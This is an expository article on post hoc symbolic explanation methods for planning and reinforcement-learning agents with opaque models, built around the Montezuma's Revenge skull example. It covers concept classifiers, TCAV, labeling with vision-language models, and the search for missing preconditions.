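# Symbolic explanations for agents whose internal models are learned and uninterpretable

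## Agents that plan without a model people can read

Post hoc symbolic explanation is a family of methods for explaining an artificial agent's choices after it has made them, in words the user supplies. The methods suit agents that decide with a neural network, a simulator or some other model of their task that people cannot read. The user lists concepts that seem relevant, such as "the skull is on the left". Software learns to detect each concept in the agent's internal data, then builds a small, readable description of the part of the task the user is asking about and draws the explanation from it. The methods combine research in automated planning and reinforcement learning.

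### States, actions, plans and policies

A state is a complete configuration of the agent's world, and an action turns one state into another. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, illustrate this with a person, a door and a set of keys. The person is inside or outside, with or without the keys, and the door is locked or open, which makes 2³ = 8 states. A transition function gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state. It is undefined for some combinations, such as opening the locked door without the keys. Suppose the person starts inside, without the keys, behind a locked door, and the goal is to be outside with the keys. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, in this case getting the keys, opening the door and leaving.

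A plan fixes its actions in advance. A policy, which is what reinforcement learning usually produces, gives an action for every state the agent might meet. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues, distinguishes planning, which derives decisions from a model of the task, from reinforcement learning, which gets them from experience in an environment or a simulator. The fields overlap, because an agent can learn a model from experience and then plan with it.

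Eight states fit on a page, but most tasks are far larger. In a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, the single action "load" has 45 million possible instances. Planners therefore describe a state by the facts that hold in it, and an action by the facts it needs and the facts it changes. This way of writing goes back to STRIPS, a planner that the Stanford Research Institute developed in 1971 for a robot named Shakey. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold before the agent can execute it, and its effects are the facts it makes true or false. The standard notation today is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which dates from the first International Planning Competition in 1998. In PDDL, unlocking the door could look like this:

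```
(:action unlock
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (door-locked) (has-key))
  :effect (and (not (door-locked))
               (increase (total-cost) 1)))
```

The last line is the action's cost. Each unlocking adds 1 to the plan's total cost, and a plan is optimal if it reaches the goal with the lowest possible total. The rules of IPC-2008, the competition's 2008 round, don't allow negative costs, so the total never falls as a plan goes on.

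### Explanations that quote the model

Plans are fairly easy to explain when a person chose the terms they use, such as "door-locked" and "has-key". If someone asks why the plan does not begin with unlocking the door, a program can compare the preconditions for unlocking it with the starting state, find that "has-key" is false, and print that.

Explainable planning, the field that studies such answers, developed around models of this kind. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) listed questions that a planner should be able to answer. They rejected "because it got me closer to the goal" as an answer to "why did you do that?". They thought that people who ask this about a short plan are usually implying that they would have done something else. In *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018) put "Why would you do this rather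 than that?" among the questions that users ask most. Such a question is contrastive, and the alternative plan that the user expected is called the foil.

Planning researchers have built several tools for explaining an agent's behavior. Some trace causal links, which connect an action to the later action that depends on its effect. Others use model reconciliation, which corrects the user's mistaken picture of the agent's model. Both draw directly on the model. Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, point out that most work in the field assumes that people have specified this model. Baier and colleagues later saw no reason in principle why model reconciliation should not apply to reinforcement learning, but found that researchers had still done very little to extend it there.

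### The skull in *Montezuma's Revenge*

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 video game that reinforcement learning researchers use as a test because progress requires long sequences of correct moves. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) uses the game's first screen as its running example. The player's character starts on the highest platform and has to reach a key on the left side of the screen. In the agent's plan, which has a total cost of 20, the character goes down to the lowest level, moves left, jumps over a skull on the ground and continues to the key. A user who does not know the rules asks why the character did not just walk left.

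With a hand-written model, the answer would be a single precondition about the skull for the action "move left". This agent has no such precondition and works instead on the contents of the game console's memory. Sreedharan and colleagues describe that memory as an array of 256 bytes, but the Atari 2600 has only 128, according to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the standard software for testing agents on Atari games. The Farama Foundation's current documentation also gives 128 bytes, each with a value from 0 to 255, which may be where the larger number came from. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that the small figure is not a typo.

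The game's memory includes the skull's position, but no byte is labeled "skull". A programming notebook from the University of Stuttgart uses an annotation tool to read the position, and at one moment of play the character's horizontal position is 46 and the skull's is 58. Before the tool could work, somebody had to figure out which byte holds which number, and an ordinary user doesn't have that information. Even a user who did would not find "the skull is on the left" stored in any byte, because it is a relation between two bytes.

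The agent can still check the user's suggestion by running it. Sreedharan and colleagues write the agent's model as a tuple ⟨*S*, *A*, *T*, *C*⟩, where *S* is the set of states, *A* the set of actions, *T* the transition function and *C* the cost of each action in each state. When an action is impossible or breaks a hard constraint, *T* returns a special failure state, written ⊥. Walking left into the skull leads to ⊥. In their account an agent has grounds for preferring its own plan π to a foil π_f in two cases. Either the foil is invalid, because it ends in ⊥ or misses the goal, or it is valid but costs more than the plan:

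*C*(*I*, π) < *C*(*I*, π_f)

Here *I* is the initial state and *C* is the total cost of the sequence. If the foil is at least as good as the plan, the agent can switch to it.

So the model predicts that walking left fails, and at which step, but it does not give a reason the user could follow. The agent could replay the failed attempt on the screen to show the character dying, but many rules could explain that one replay. The skull might be deadly, or the character might not be allowed to walk left on that platform at all. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's choice, leave a similar doubt about what in the highlighted region matters. Baier and colleagues add that highlighting the inputs behind a single action does not show how the action serves the agent's longer-term aim.

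In Sreedharan and colleagues' tests on Montezuma's Revenge, the model was the game's own simulator, not a trained network. Programmers wrote the simulator in ordinary code, but this makes no difference to the user. A model is inscrutable here if the user cannot read how it represents the task, however it was produced.

### Vocabulary mismatch

Sreedharan and Kambhampati call this obstacle vocabulary mismatch, meaning that the system handles the task in terms that a user with the relevant background may not understand. Translating the model into PDDL does not by itself remove the mismatch. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) distinguish the form of a model from the terms that fill it. The form is easier to supply, since STRIPS can express any deterministic task with a goal and finitely many states and actions. A programmer could write correct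 PDDL that explains nothing by inventing one fact for every memory state, calling them "state-1", "state-2" and so on, and writing preconditions that list the states where each action works.

Programs that invent their own symbols have a milder version of the same problem. Many PDDL models with quite different facts can fit the same set of transitions, and a learning program won't necessarily choose one whose facts people have words for. Sreedharan and Kambhampati conclude that people must supply at least part of the vocabulary.

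In this game, only the states need translating. The agent's actions are the console's 18 joystick inputs, and players already understand inputs such as "left" or "jump". A robot arm's actions are harder to translate, because its controller may work in joint angles while the person watching thinks of picking up a cup.

### The case for a symbolic interface

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) generalize from problems like these in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*. They argue that AI systems that deal with people need a symbolic interface, a layer that works in concepts people already have, whether or not the system uses symbols in its own reasoning. They take no position on whether it should.

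The authors argue that people and machines need shared symbols because the alternatives are worse. Without them, people would have to learn the machine's internal representations, which the authors consider a poor way to design the future, or both sides would have to exchange raw material such as images, video and recorded movements. The authors contend that relying on raw material alone will not scale to more complex tasks with a sequence of decisions, because it puts too heavy a mental load on people. Symbols that the machine has made up for its own efficiency would not help, since people would have to learn those too. The authors want to add symbols to pictures and demonstrations, not replace them. They also want users to be able to advise the agent through the interface, stating constraints or preferences in the same terms the agent uses to explain itself.

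This is a position paper, and it supports its claim about mental effort with argument rather than measurements. Whether a sentence is easier for people to understand than a picture probably depends on the task. The argument looks strong for the skull, because the missing rule can be stated in a few words but would take many replays to show. It is weaker for a skill like balancing, which people have trouble putting into words.

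Other researchers prefer to build agents that reason in readable terms from the start, which would leave much less to translate. *GRAIL* (2026), a paper on grounding concepts for agents that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, is a recent example. Sreedharan and Kambhampati acknowledge that this approach ensures that the chosen concepts enter into the agent's decisions, but they object that the agent can then do no better than its vocabulary permits. They cite a view common in reinforcement learning, and put forward in Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", that representations engineered by people get in the way of more general methods that scale. If the vocabulary is used only for explanation, a missing concept may leave a user's question unanswered but does not make the agent play any worse. The drawback is that the explanation and the decision then come from different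 processes.

Explanations after the fact can also describe the agent's policy instead of the task. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) evaluates logical rules that represent what an agent does. Such a rule might state when the character jumps, but the user who wanted to walk left needs a rule about the game that states what walking left requires.

### From concepts to an answer

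Sreedharan and colleagues supply that rule by learning part of a symbolic model, which describes actions by their preconditions, effects and costs in the user's concepts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes the method as a surrogate model, a readable stand-in for something unreadable. The agent's own model can be a network, a table or a simulator, as long as one can sample experiences from it, each consisting of a state, an action and the resulting state. The method assumes that the agent's decisions are sound according to that model. In its basic form, it also assumes a deterministic task, where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

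1. Collect concepts. The user, or an expert on the task, lists facts that are true or false in any given state and might affect what happens. For this screen they include being on a ladder, holding the key and standing next to the skull.

2. Train a classifier for each concept, a learned function that takes one of the agent's states and outputs whether the concept holds there. The training data are example states with and without the concept. People can label such examples only if they can see the states, and Atari games allow this because a screen picture goes with the memory contents. With all the classifiers in place, software can turn a row of bytes into a list of the concepts that are true.

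3. Sample the agent's model. Once the user has proposed a foil and the model has shown where it fails, the software starts from states along the plan or the foil, wanders off at random for a limited number of steps, and records where the failed action works.

4. Learn the relevant part of a symbolic model. For an invalid foil this is a single precondition that was missing when the action failed. For a foil that is valid but too expensive, it is a lower bound on what some of its actions cost. The result only has to match the agent's model in the region that the samples cover, which keeps it short. Sreedharan and Kambhampati give the example of a sword, which protects the character from the skull. Over the whole game, moving left requires that the character is not next to the skull or has a sword. The first screen offers no sword, so there the condition shrinks to not being next to the skull.

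5. Attach a confidence. Samples are finite and classifiers make mistakes, so the software calculates the probability that the precondition or cost bound is correct, and it withholds explanations that fall below a threshold.

6. Answer the user. In the example, the action "move left" failed because its precondition, "skull not on left", was false in that state.

The fourth step can also rule out every candidate concept as the missing precondition. This happens when each concept is absent from at least one sampled state where the failed action works. The software then reports that the user's list is incomplete.

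## Turning the user's words into classifiers

After the second step, the method works with a state mostly in the form that the concept classifiers give it, so their mistakes carry through to the explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues write *c_i*(*s*) = 1 when the classifier for the *i*-th concept detects it in state *s*. They use ℂ for the whole set of classifiers and define

ℂ(*s*) = {*c_i* ∈ ℂ : *c_i*(*s*) = 1}

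ℂ(*s*) is the set of concepts that are true in *s*. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "on a ladder", "holding the key", "skull on the left" and "on the lowest level". When the character stands just to the right of the skull, the classifiers should output 0, 0, 1 and 1, so ℂ(*s*) contains two concepts. Many different memory states produce the same set, and an explanation in this vocabulary can't distinguish between them.

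### Naming the concepts

The researchers wrote the concepts for *Montezuma's Revenge* themselves, ten for each of two screens. For their other test game, Sokoban, they asked people for concepts. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target, and the researchers made two variants of it. Sokoban-switch adds a switch, and pushing the box while the switch is off either fails or carries a penalty of 10 instead of 1, depending on the version. In Sokoban-cell, pushing the box from certain pink cells carries a penalty of 10.

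Graduate students who did not know the research played these games in a web browser and then described concepts that seemed relevant to particular actions. The survey introduced the idea of a concept with three examples from Pac-Man. The researchers merged answers that meant the same thing and discarded those that described strategies, along with four they could not understand. They report 25 unique concepts from six participants for Sokoban-switch and 38 from seven participants for Sokoban-cell.

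They then cut the lists to 18 and 32, mainly by dropping concepts that rarely or never appeared in sampled game states. This is hard to avoid because a classifier needs examples, but a rare condition may be the reason a foil fails. Finally, they doubled each list by adding the negation of every concept. This requires no extra work from the user, and the skull example depends on it because the missing precondition is "skull *not* on the left".

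The same word can need different definitions in different tasks. *GRAIL* gives the example of "left of" in three Atari games. In *Kangaroo*, being left of a ladder is only useful if the player is on the same platform. In *Seaquest*, height makes no difference, and in *Skiing*, the player's position relative to the midpoint between two flags matters. The GRAIL software starts from a generic definition written by a language model and adjusts it as the agent plays, which can improve the score but move the definition away from the word's ordinary meaning. An explanation has to use the user's meaning, since a precondition about "left" would mislead anyone who uses the word differently. With the skull, somebody has to decide how close it must be to count and build that decision into the examples.

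### Labeling the examples

A user could in principle supply the positive and negative examples for each concept, but scripts did so in these experiments. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers took random walks from states in the agent's plan and recorded the states where the walks ended. Scripts then used the rules of the game and the values of particular bytes to find states where a concept held. The researchers added twice as many negative examples, chosen at random. They trained the classifiers on 70 percent of the data and tested them on the rest.

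| | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Sokoban-switch | Sokoban-cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who named the concepts | Researchers | 6 participants | 7 participants |
| Concepts used, before negations | 10 per screen | 18 | 32 |
| Classifier input | Game memory | Images | Images |
| Positive examples per concept | About 600 | 216 on average | 178 on average |
| Type of classifier | AdaBoost | Convolutional network | Convolutional network |
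| Average test accuracy | 99.72% | 99.46% | 99.34% |

AdaBoost combines many weak tests into a weighted sum, and with the default settings used here, each test compares a single byte with a threshold. Convolutional networks are neural networks designed for images. The accuracy of individual classifiers for *Montezuma's Revenge* ranged from 98.57 to 100 percent.

These figures measure how well the classifiers reproduce the scripts' labels, not whether an ordinary user could have trained the classifiers. At 600 positive and 1,200 negative examples for each of ten concepts, one screen requires about 18,000 yes-or-no judgments. At two seconds each, that would take a person ten hours, and people get tired and change their minds about borderline cases. A script that can label states could also do the classifier's job. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how the later steps work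 with good classifiers than about how to get those classifiers.

Sreedharan and colleagues recognize that one user may find it taxing to supply every concept. They suggest shared databases of common concepts for each kind of task. For everyday scenes, they suggest using existing software that recognizes objects and their relations.

### How small errors add up

Accuracy can also make detection look better than it is. In the sampled states of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the rarest concept held 0.05 percent of the time and the most common 20.6 percent. A program that always answered "no" for the rarest concept would be right in 99.95 percent of those states and never detect it. The same program would score only about 67 percent on the game's test data, because a third of those examples are positive. Accuracy could be more misleading for the Sokoban classifiers, because the researchers used all the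 remaining samples as negatives. If 200 of 20,000 samples were positive, always answering "no" would score 99 percent.

Even a fair test on balanced data is a poor guide to how a classifier performs on rare concepts. Suppose a concept holds in 5 of 10,000 states, and the classifier is wrong 0.28 percent of the time, the average error for *Montezuma's Revenge*. It will probably find all 5, but it will also produce about 28 false alarms, so most of its "yes" answers will be wrong. It would help to know precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the classifier finds.

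The same error rate can ruin the search for a missing precondition, which in its simplest form rejects a concept after a single state where the action seems to work without it. Suppose "skull not on the left" really is a precondition of moving left, and the software checks 500 states where moving left works. The concept holds in all 500, but with an error rate of 0.28 percent the classifier will misread 1.4 of them on average. The probability of at least one misreading is

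1 − 0.9972⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.75

So the search has about a three-in-four chance of rejecting the right answer. With 100 states, the chance is 24 percent. With the least accurate classifier, which is 98.57 percent accurate, the chance is 76 percent for 100 states and almost 100 percent for 500.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally common in both directions. Real errors tend to cluster in similar-looking states, so the exact probabilities will differ. Sreedharan and colleagues found that some of their less accurate classifiers did cause the search to eliminate the correct precondition in practice, leaving an empty list, as if the user's vocabulary were incomplete. They solved this by letting each reading raise or lower a concept's probability instead of rejecting the concept outright.

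They also raised the cutoff on the first screen, counting a concept as present only if the classifier gave it a probability above 0.55. This reduces false positives, which helps with negated concepts, because falsely detecting the skull on the left makes "skull not on the left" look absent. For a concept without a "not", the higher cutoff makes the search more likely to reject a true precondition.

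### Concepts in a network's activations

A concept classifier can also take its input from the agent's own neural network. Its activations are the numbers that each layer computes from an input. This idea comes from work on one-shot decisions, such as naming the object in a photo, where there is no plan to explain. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors and a procedure called TCAV for testing with them. For the question of whether stripes matter when a network recognizes zebras, it goes like this:

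1. Collect photos of striped things and a set of random photos.

2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations *f_l*(*x*) at some layer *l*.

3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the concept activation vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to it, pointing toward the striped examples.

4. Take a zebra photo *x* and calculate how the network's score for "zebra", *h*, changes if the activations move slightly in that direction. This is the directional derivative *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f_l*(*x*)) · *v*.

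5. Repeat this for all the zebra photos. The TCAV score is the fraction for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

6. Train the vector again with different random photos, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

The last step is necessary because even a random set of photos yields a vector. In one network, the test rejected vectors for "dotted" that had seemed important for recognizing zebras.

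A small set of examples can be enough. For the dumbbell class, 30 pictures per concept were enough to identify arms as more important than the other concepts tested. But the vector represents whatever the examples have in common, which may not be what the user had in mind. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. Vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, also tend to point in similar directions, so part of one concept's score may come from the other.

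TCAV tests two claims. The third step tests whether a classifier can decode the concept from the network's activations, and the fourth and fifth steps test whether the network's output depends on the concept. High accuracy in the third step doesn't establish the second claim, because the activations may contain plenty of information that doesn't affect the output.

Kim and colleagues checked the second part in an experiment where they could estimate the right answer. They trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, varying how often the captions were wrong, and then tested the networks on photos without captions. The networks still recognized cabs well, so they must have relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, some networks relied more on the caption than others, and the scores closely followed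 these differences. Fifty people tried to judge from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and they were right 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

The classifiers for *Montezuma's Revenge* don't support either claim about an agent, because they took the game's memory as input. Their accuracy shows that "skull on the left" can be recognized from the game's state. That is enough to state a rule of the game, but finding out whether an agent uses the concept requires a separate test on the agent.

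### Getting by with fewer labels

If scripts aren't available, the main difficulty is the number of labels needed. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this number for agents that choose their actions through a layer of concepts. These agents differ from those that post hoc methods explain, but they need the same kind of training data. An earlier method needed labels for every state the agent met during training, between 1 million and 15 million in total. LICORICE used between 300 and 5,000, and its agents earned almost the same reward in all five test environments.

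The savings come from choosing states carefully. The software keeps only a random fraction of the states it passes through, because neighboring states are nearly identical. It collects labels in several rounds as the agent improves, since a beginner never reaches the later parts of a task. Within each round it trains several concept models, five in these experiments, and requests labels where they disagree most. For a concept with distinct values, the measure of disagreement is

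α(*s*) = 1 − (share of models that give the most common answer)

If three of five models output "open" for a door and two output "closed", α is 0.4. If all five agree, α is 0, and labeling the state would probably improve the models little.

In DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent needs a key to get through a door, 300 labels reduced the average concept error to 5 percent. The error was 27 percent after labeling 300 randomly chosen states and 46 percent after labeling the first 300 states. Each label covers all 12 concepts in a state, so 300 labels contain 3,600 values. The labels came from the environment's source code, so the result doesn't reflect human error, although Ye and colleagues describe this setting as perfect human annotation. In the Atari game *Pong*, where some concepts have hundreds of possible values, the error was still 24 percent after 5,000 labels.

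An error of 5 percent was low enough for the agent to earn 99 percent of the maximum reward in DoorKey, but it would be much too high for a search that rejects a concept after one bad reading. Over 100 states, such a search would have a more than 99 percent chance of misreading a true precondition at least once.

### Vision-language models as labelers

Vision-language models take images and text as input, so they could replace both the scripts and the people. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three ways to get concept labels from such models. The first measures how similar the model's internal representations of the image and the concept's name are. The second uses an object detector that accepts arbitrary words, and the third asks the model a yes-or-no question about the image. The third works best for relations such as "on the left", because an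 image can resemble a phrase, or contain the right objects, without the relation being true.

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used yes-or-no questions for a robot arm that does kitchen tasks. A language model proposed concepts for each task, such as "bread inside microwave", and the researchers removed the ambiguous and redundant ones, leaving between 11 and 21. GPT-5.1 then judged every concept in the first of every 50 camera frames, and the researchers copied its answers to the other 49 to save money. They trained a small concept layer on these labels in less than two minutes per task, after which the robot ran without GPT-5.1. When they replaced the yes-or-no labels with similarity scores from CLIP, an older image-and-text model, the robot's choices got substantially worse on all four tasks.

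The accuracy of such labels depends heavily on the concept. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, label their environments. In DoorKey it was wrong 30 percent of the time on average, and 38 percent of the time on whether the door was open, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip. In *Boxing*, where it had to estimate positions to within five pixels, the error was 82 percent. The classifier trained on GPT-4o's DoorKey labels had an error of 31 percent, so training did not average out the mistakes. Adding more labels didn't reliably reduce the error either, and in some environments the error rose and fell as the number of labels grew.

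Newer models do well on some concepts. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions generated from PDDL, such as whether the agent is holding a bowl. In a world of colored blocks, the stronger models were almost perfect on "left of", "right of" and "on". In a simulated household, even the strongest stayed below 90 percent on "next to", "open" and "reachable", partly because these are hard to judge from a single viewpoint. Overall performance differed little between GPT-4.1 and the later GPT-5.2. One attempt at a task can require 120 answers, and a single wrong one can derail the plan. If errors are independent, a model with 99 percent accuracy has only about a 30 percent chance of getting all 120 right.

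Labeling errors often do less harm in training an agent than in explaining its behavior. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used concepts from a vision-language model to steer a robot's exploration toward relevant objects. The robot learned to predict the concepts as a side task instead of acting on the labels directly, and the method still worked when the researchers added errors on purpose. An explanation that rests on a few labels has no such protection. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the bread was already in the microwave, but the classifier gave "bread inside microwave" a value of 0.555, just under the cutoff of 0.578. So the robot chose to open the microwave instead of closing it, and correcting that one value changed its choice.

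The labeler's instructions can bias its errors in one direction. Wen and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to be strict and conservative: "If uncertain, output 0." That is reasonable for avoiding imaginary objects, but anyone who reuses the prompt to look for preconditions should expect it to mark more true concepts as absent, which is the error that makes the simple search reject the right answer.

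## Finding the precondition that an alternative plan violates

A precondition is correct if it belongs to a symbolic model that matches the agent's own model. Sreedharan and colleagues require the two models to match only on a chosen region of the agent's states, written Ŝ, and call such a symbolic model a local symbolic approximation.

### When a symbolic model matches the agent's

Each of the agent's actions *a* has a symbolic counterpart *a*′, which turns one set of concepts into another. The symbolic model also has a cost function of its own, *C*′. It is a local symbolic approximation if it meets three conditions for every state *s* in Ŝ and every action *a*:

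1. The transitions match: *a*′(ℂ(*s*)) = ℂ(*T*(*s*, *a*)). One can run the action in the agent's model and then apply the classifiers, or apply the classifiers first and then run the symbolic action, and get the same concepts either way. The failure state ⊥ translates to itself, so an action fails in one model exactly when it fails in the other.

2. The costs match: *C*′(ℂ(*s*), *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*).

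3. The symbolic goal is whatever the goal states have in common: ℂ(𝔾) = ⋂ ℂ(*s_g*), where *s_g* runs through the goal states in Ŝ. If the character is holding the key in all of them, "holding the key" is part of the goal.

The condition on goals alone would accept some failed plans. If the vocabulary had no concept for holding the key, the goal states might share only "not on a ladder", which is also true of many states without the key. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore add an action that works only in goal states to the end of the plan. A foil that misses the goal then fails at this action, and the software can explain that failure like any other.

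No symbolic model can meet the first condition if two states in the region have the same concepts but the same action has different results in them. For example, if the vocabulary lacks "skull on the left", a state with the character next to the skull has the same set of concepts, *X*, as a state with the character on an empty stretch of the lowest level. Moving left fails in the first state and works in the second, so *a*′(*X*) would have to both equal ⊥ and not equal ⊥.

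Adding "skull on the left" removes this conflict but leaves a subtler one. The character could be one step short of the point where that concept becomes true, or at the far end of the platform. In both states it is on the lowest level with no skull directly to its left, and it can move left. After the move, the skull is on the left only in the first case, so the transitions still don't match. This doesn't matter for explaining the failure, which depends on the states where the action works, not the states it leads to. In practice, the software builds only the precondition it needs, never a complete local symbolic approximation.

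### What a list of concepts can express

Sreedharan and colleagues prove three propositions about these models. The first is that a local symbolic approximation always exists if the region and the set of actions are finite. They prove this by creating one concept for each state and listing every transition and cost separately, so the result is as unreadable as PDDL built from facts like "state-1" and "state-2". The proposition shows that the symbolic form is flexible enough to approximate the agent's model, but not that any user's concepts are enough to build that approximation.

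The proof also contains a slip. It gives the precondition of an action that fails in states 1 and 2 as "not in state 1 or not in state 2", which is always true because the agent can't be in both states at once. Replacing "or" with "and" fixes the proof.

The second proposition concerns preferences. If the agent's plan is at least as good as the foil in the agent's model, the same is true in any local symbolic approximation that covers all the states the two plans pass through. Failures and costs carry over to the approximation, so a small model is enough to justify the agent's choice. However, the guarantee requires an exact match between the approximation and the agent's model, which learning from samples can't ensure.

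The third proposition deals with preconditions more complicated than a list of concepts joined by "and", which is all these symbolic models allow. Some rules need an "or", such as "not next to the skull or has a sword". One can rewrite any logical formula as clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins concepts or their negations by "or". Treating each clause as a new concept turns the precondition back into a plain list. The user doesn't have to label anything extra, because software can compute the sword clause from the classifiers for the skull and the sword.

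The difficulty is the number of possible clauses. Each of *n* basic concepts can appear in a clause as it is, appear negated or be left out. Leaving out the empty clause, that makes

3*ⁿ* − 1

compound concepts. For the 10 concepts on a *Montezuma's Revenge* screen there are 59,048, and for the 18 concepts in Sokoban-switch about 387 million. Most would also make poor explanations, since few people could follow a clause with ten alternatives. With a limit of two concepts per clause, the number drops to 2*n*², which is 200 for the game screen and 648 for Sokoban-switch. In their experiments, Sreedharan and colleagues used only single concepts and their negations.

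### The search, line by line

The agent's model runs the foil one action at a time until an action returns ⊥. Call that action *a*_fail and the state just before it *s*_fail. The software then looks for the missing precondition, using at most ℓ samples:

```
H ← all concepts absent from s_fail
repeat up to ℓ times:
    s ← a state from a random walk near the plan or foil
    if a_fail works in s:
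        H ← H ∩ ℂ(s)
        if H is empty: report that the vocabulary is incomplete
return any concept left in H
```

The first line takes as candidates only the concepts that were absent in *s*_fail, because a concept that was true there can't be the missing precondition. The list contains the negation of every concept, so exactly half of its entries are absent in any given state.

The loop uses only the sampled states where the action succeeds. All the action's preconditions must hold in such a state, so the software drops every candidate that is false there. It ignores states where the action fails, because the action may have failed there for a different reason. The running time grows in proportion to ℓ.

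The software returns only one concept, even if several preconditions were missing. Sreedharan and colleagues chose this because social science research has found that people prefer selective explanations.

This example uses four concepts, "on a ladder", "holding the key", "skull on the left" and "on the lowest level", and their negations. The foil fails when the character tries to walk left into the skull. The four sampled states below are invented.

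| State | On a ladder | Holding the key | Skull on the left | On the lowest level | "Move left" | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*_fail: next to the skull | No | No | Yes | Yes | Fails | On a ladder; holding the key; skull not on the left; not on the lowest level |
| 1: top platform | No | No | No | No | Works | Skull not on the left; not on the lowest level |
| 2: on a ladder | Yes | No | No | No | Fails | No change |
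| 3: past the skull | No | No | No | Yes | Works | Skull not on the left |
| 4: next to where the key was | No | Yes | No | No | Works | No change |

State 1 removes two candidates, because the character can move left there without a ladder or the key. State 3 removes "not on the lowest level". If the software had stopped after state 2, it might have given the user the false explanation that the character can't move left because it is on the lowest level.

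A single remaining candidate is certain to be correct if the classifiers make no mistakes and the vocabulary can express the whole precondition. Write pre(*a*) for the true preconditions of *a*. At least one of them was missing in *s*_fail, and the search never drops a true precondition, so

∅ ≠ pre(*a*_fail) \ ℂ(*s*_fail) ⊆ *H*

The middle expression stands for the missing preconditions. If *H* has one member, that member must be a missing precondition. If *H* has several, at least one of them is a missing precondition, but the software can't determine which.

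### How far to sample

Limiting the length of the random walks keeps the samples close to the plan and the foil. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this use of nearby states to LIME, a 2016 method that explains a single classification by fitting a simple model to similar inputs. For plans, Sreedharan and Kambhampati propose measuring distance by reachability, so a state is near if the agent can reach it in a few steps.

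The choice of region can change the answer. On the first screen, where there is no sword, "skull not on the left" holds whenever moving left works, so the search keeps it. Suppose the walks continue through the game until the character is holding a sword and has a skull on its left. The character can still move left, so the software drops "skull not on the left". If the list has only single concepts, the software may run out of candidates. If it includes compound concepts, the software keeps "skull not on the left or has a sword", because that holds in both kinds of state.

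Each answer is correct for its region. The shorter one is easier to understand, but it will mislead a user who takes it for a rule of the whole game and later finds a sword. Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest that software could choose the region better if it knew why the user was asking. The shorter rule is enough for someone who wants to get through the first screen, but not for someone who wants to learn the game.

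A region can also be too small. If the walks never reached the part of the lowest level beyond the skull, the software could not rule out "not on the lowest level" as a precondition. Even in a suitable region, some irrelevant concepts are hard to rule out. If a concept has no effect on the action but holds in a fraction *p* of the states where the action works, the probability that it remains a candidate after *m* such states is *p^m*. For *p* = 0.99, this is 37 percent after 100 states and 0.7 percent after 500.

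The negations of rare concepts are the hardest to rule out as preconditions. The rarest concept in the *Montezuma's Revenge* samples held only 0.05 percent of the time. If the concept is equally rare among the states where the action works, its negation has a 78 percent chance of remaining a candidate after 500 of those states are checked, even if the action doesn't require it. This is one reason the software also calculates a confidence for its answer.

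Random walks settle such cases slowly, because most of the states they reach don't distinguish between the remaining candidates. After state 1 in the table, the most useful sample would be a state where the character is on the lowest level without the skull on its left, or on a higher level with the skull on its left. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) applies this idea to robots that learn a planning model by acting. The software simulates several courses of action and picks the one for which its current hypotheses' predictions differ most. An explanation program that can run the agent's model from any state could do something similar.

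In tasks that involve chance, running the foil once may not reveal the failure. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest running it many times and explaining the worst outcome, or the most likely ones, without changing the search for the precondition. SAM+, a program for learning actions with random outcomes, finds preconditions in much the same way, by keeping the facts that were true every time the action ran (*An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models*, 2022).

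### Preconditions that are safe for planning but false as explanations

Rejecting candidate preconditions that are absent when an action works is an established technique in planning research, and Sreedharan and colleagues cite an example from 1990. Planning researchers use it for a different purpose, to learn a complete model from records of past plans and make new plans with that model. Whether a leftover candidate does harm depends on what the technique is used for.

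Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, considered agents that can't afford a failed plan, such as tiny robots delivering drugs inside a patient. These agents can't experiment and have only records of plans that worked. From the records, one can put bounds on the preconditions of an action:

∅ ⊆ pre(*a*) ⊆ ⋂ *s*

Here *s* runs through the recorded states in which the agent took action *a*. Only facts that were true in all of these states can be preconditions, but all of them could be coincidences, so the lower bound is the empty set. Stern and Juba's program uses the upper bound, treating all of these facts as preconditions. The extra preconditions may stop it from using an action that would have worked, but they never cause it to attempt one that fails. Stern and Juba prove that any plan made with the learned model also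 works in reality.

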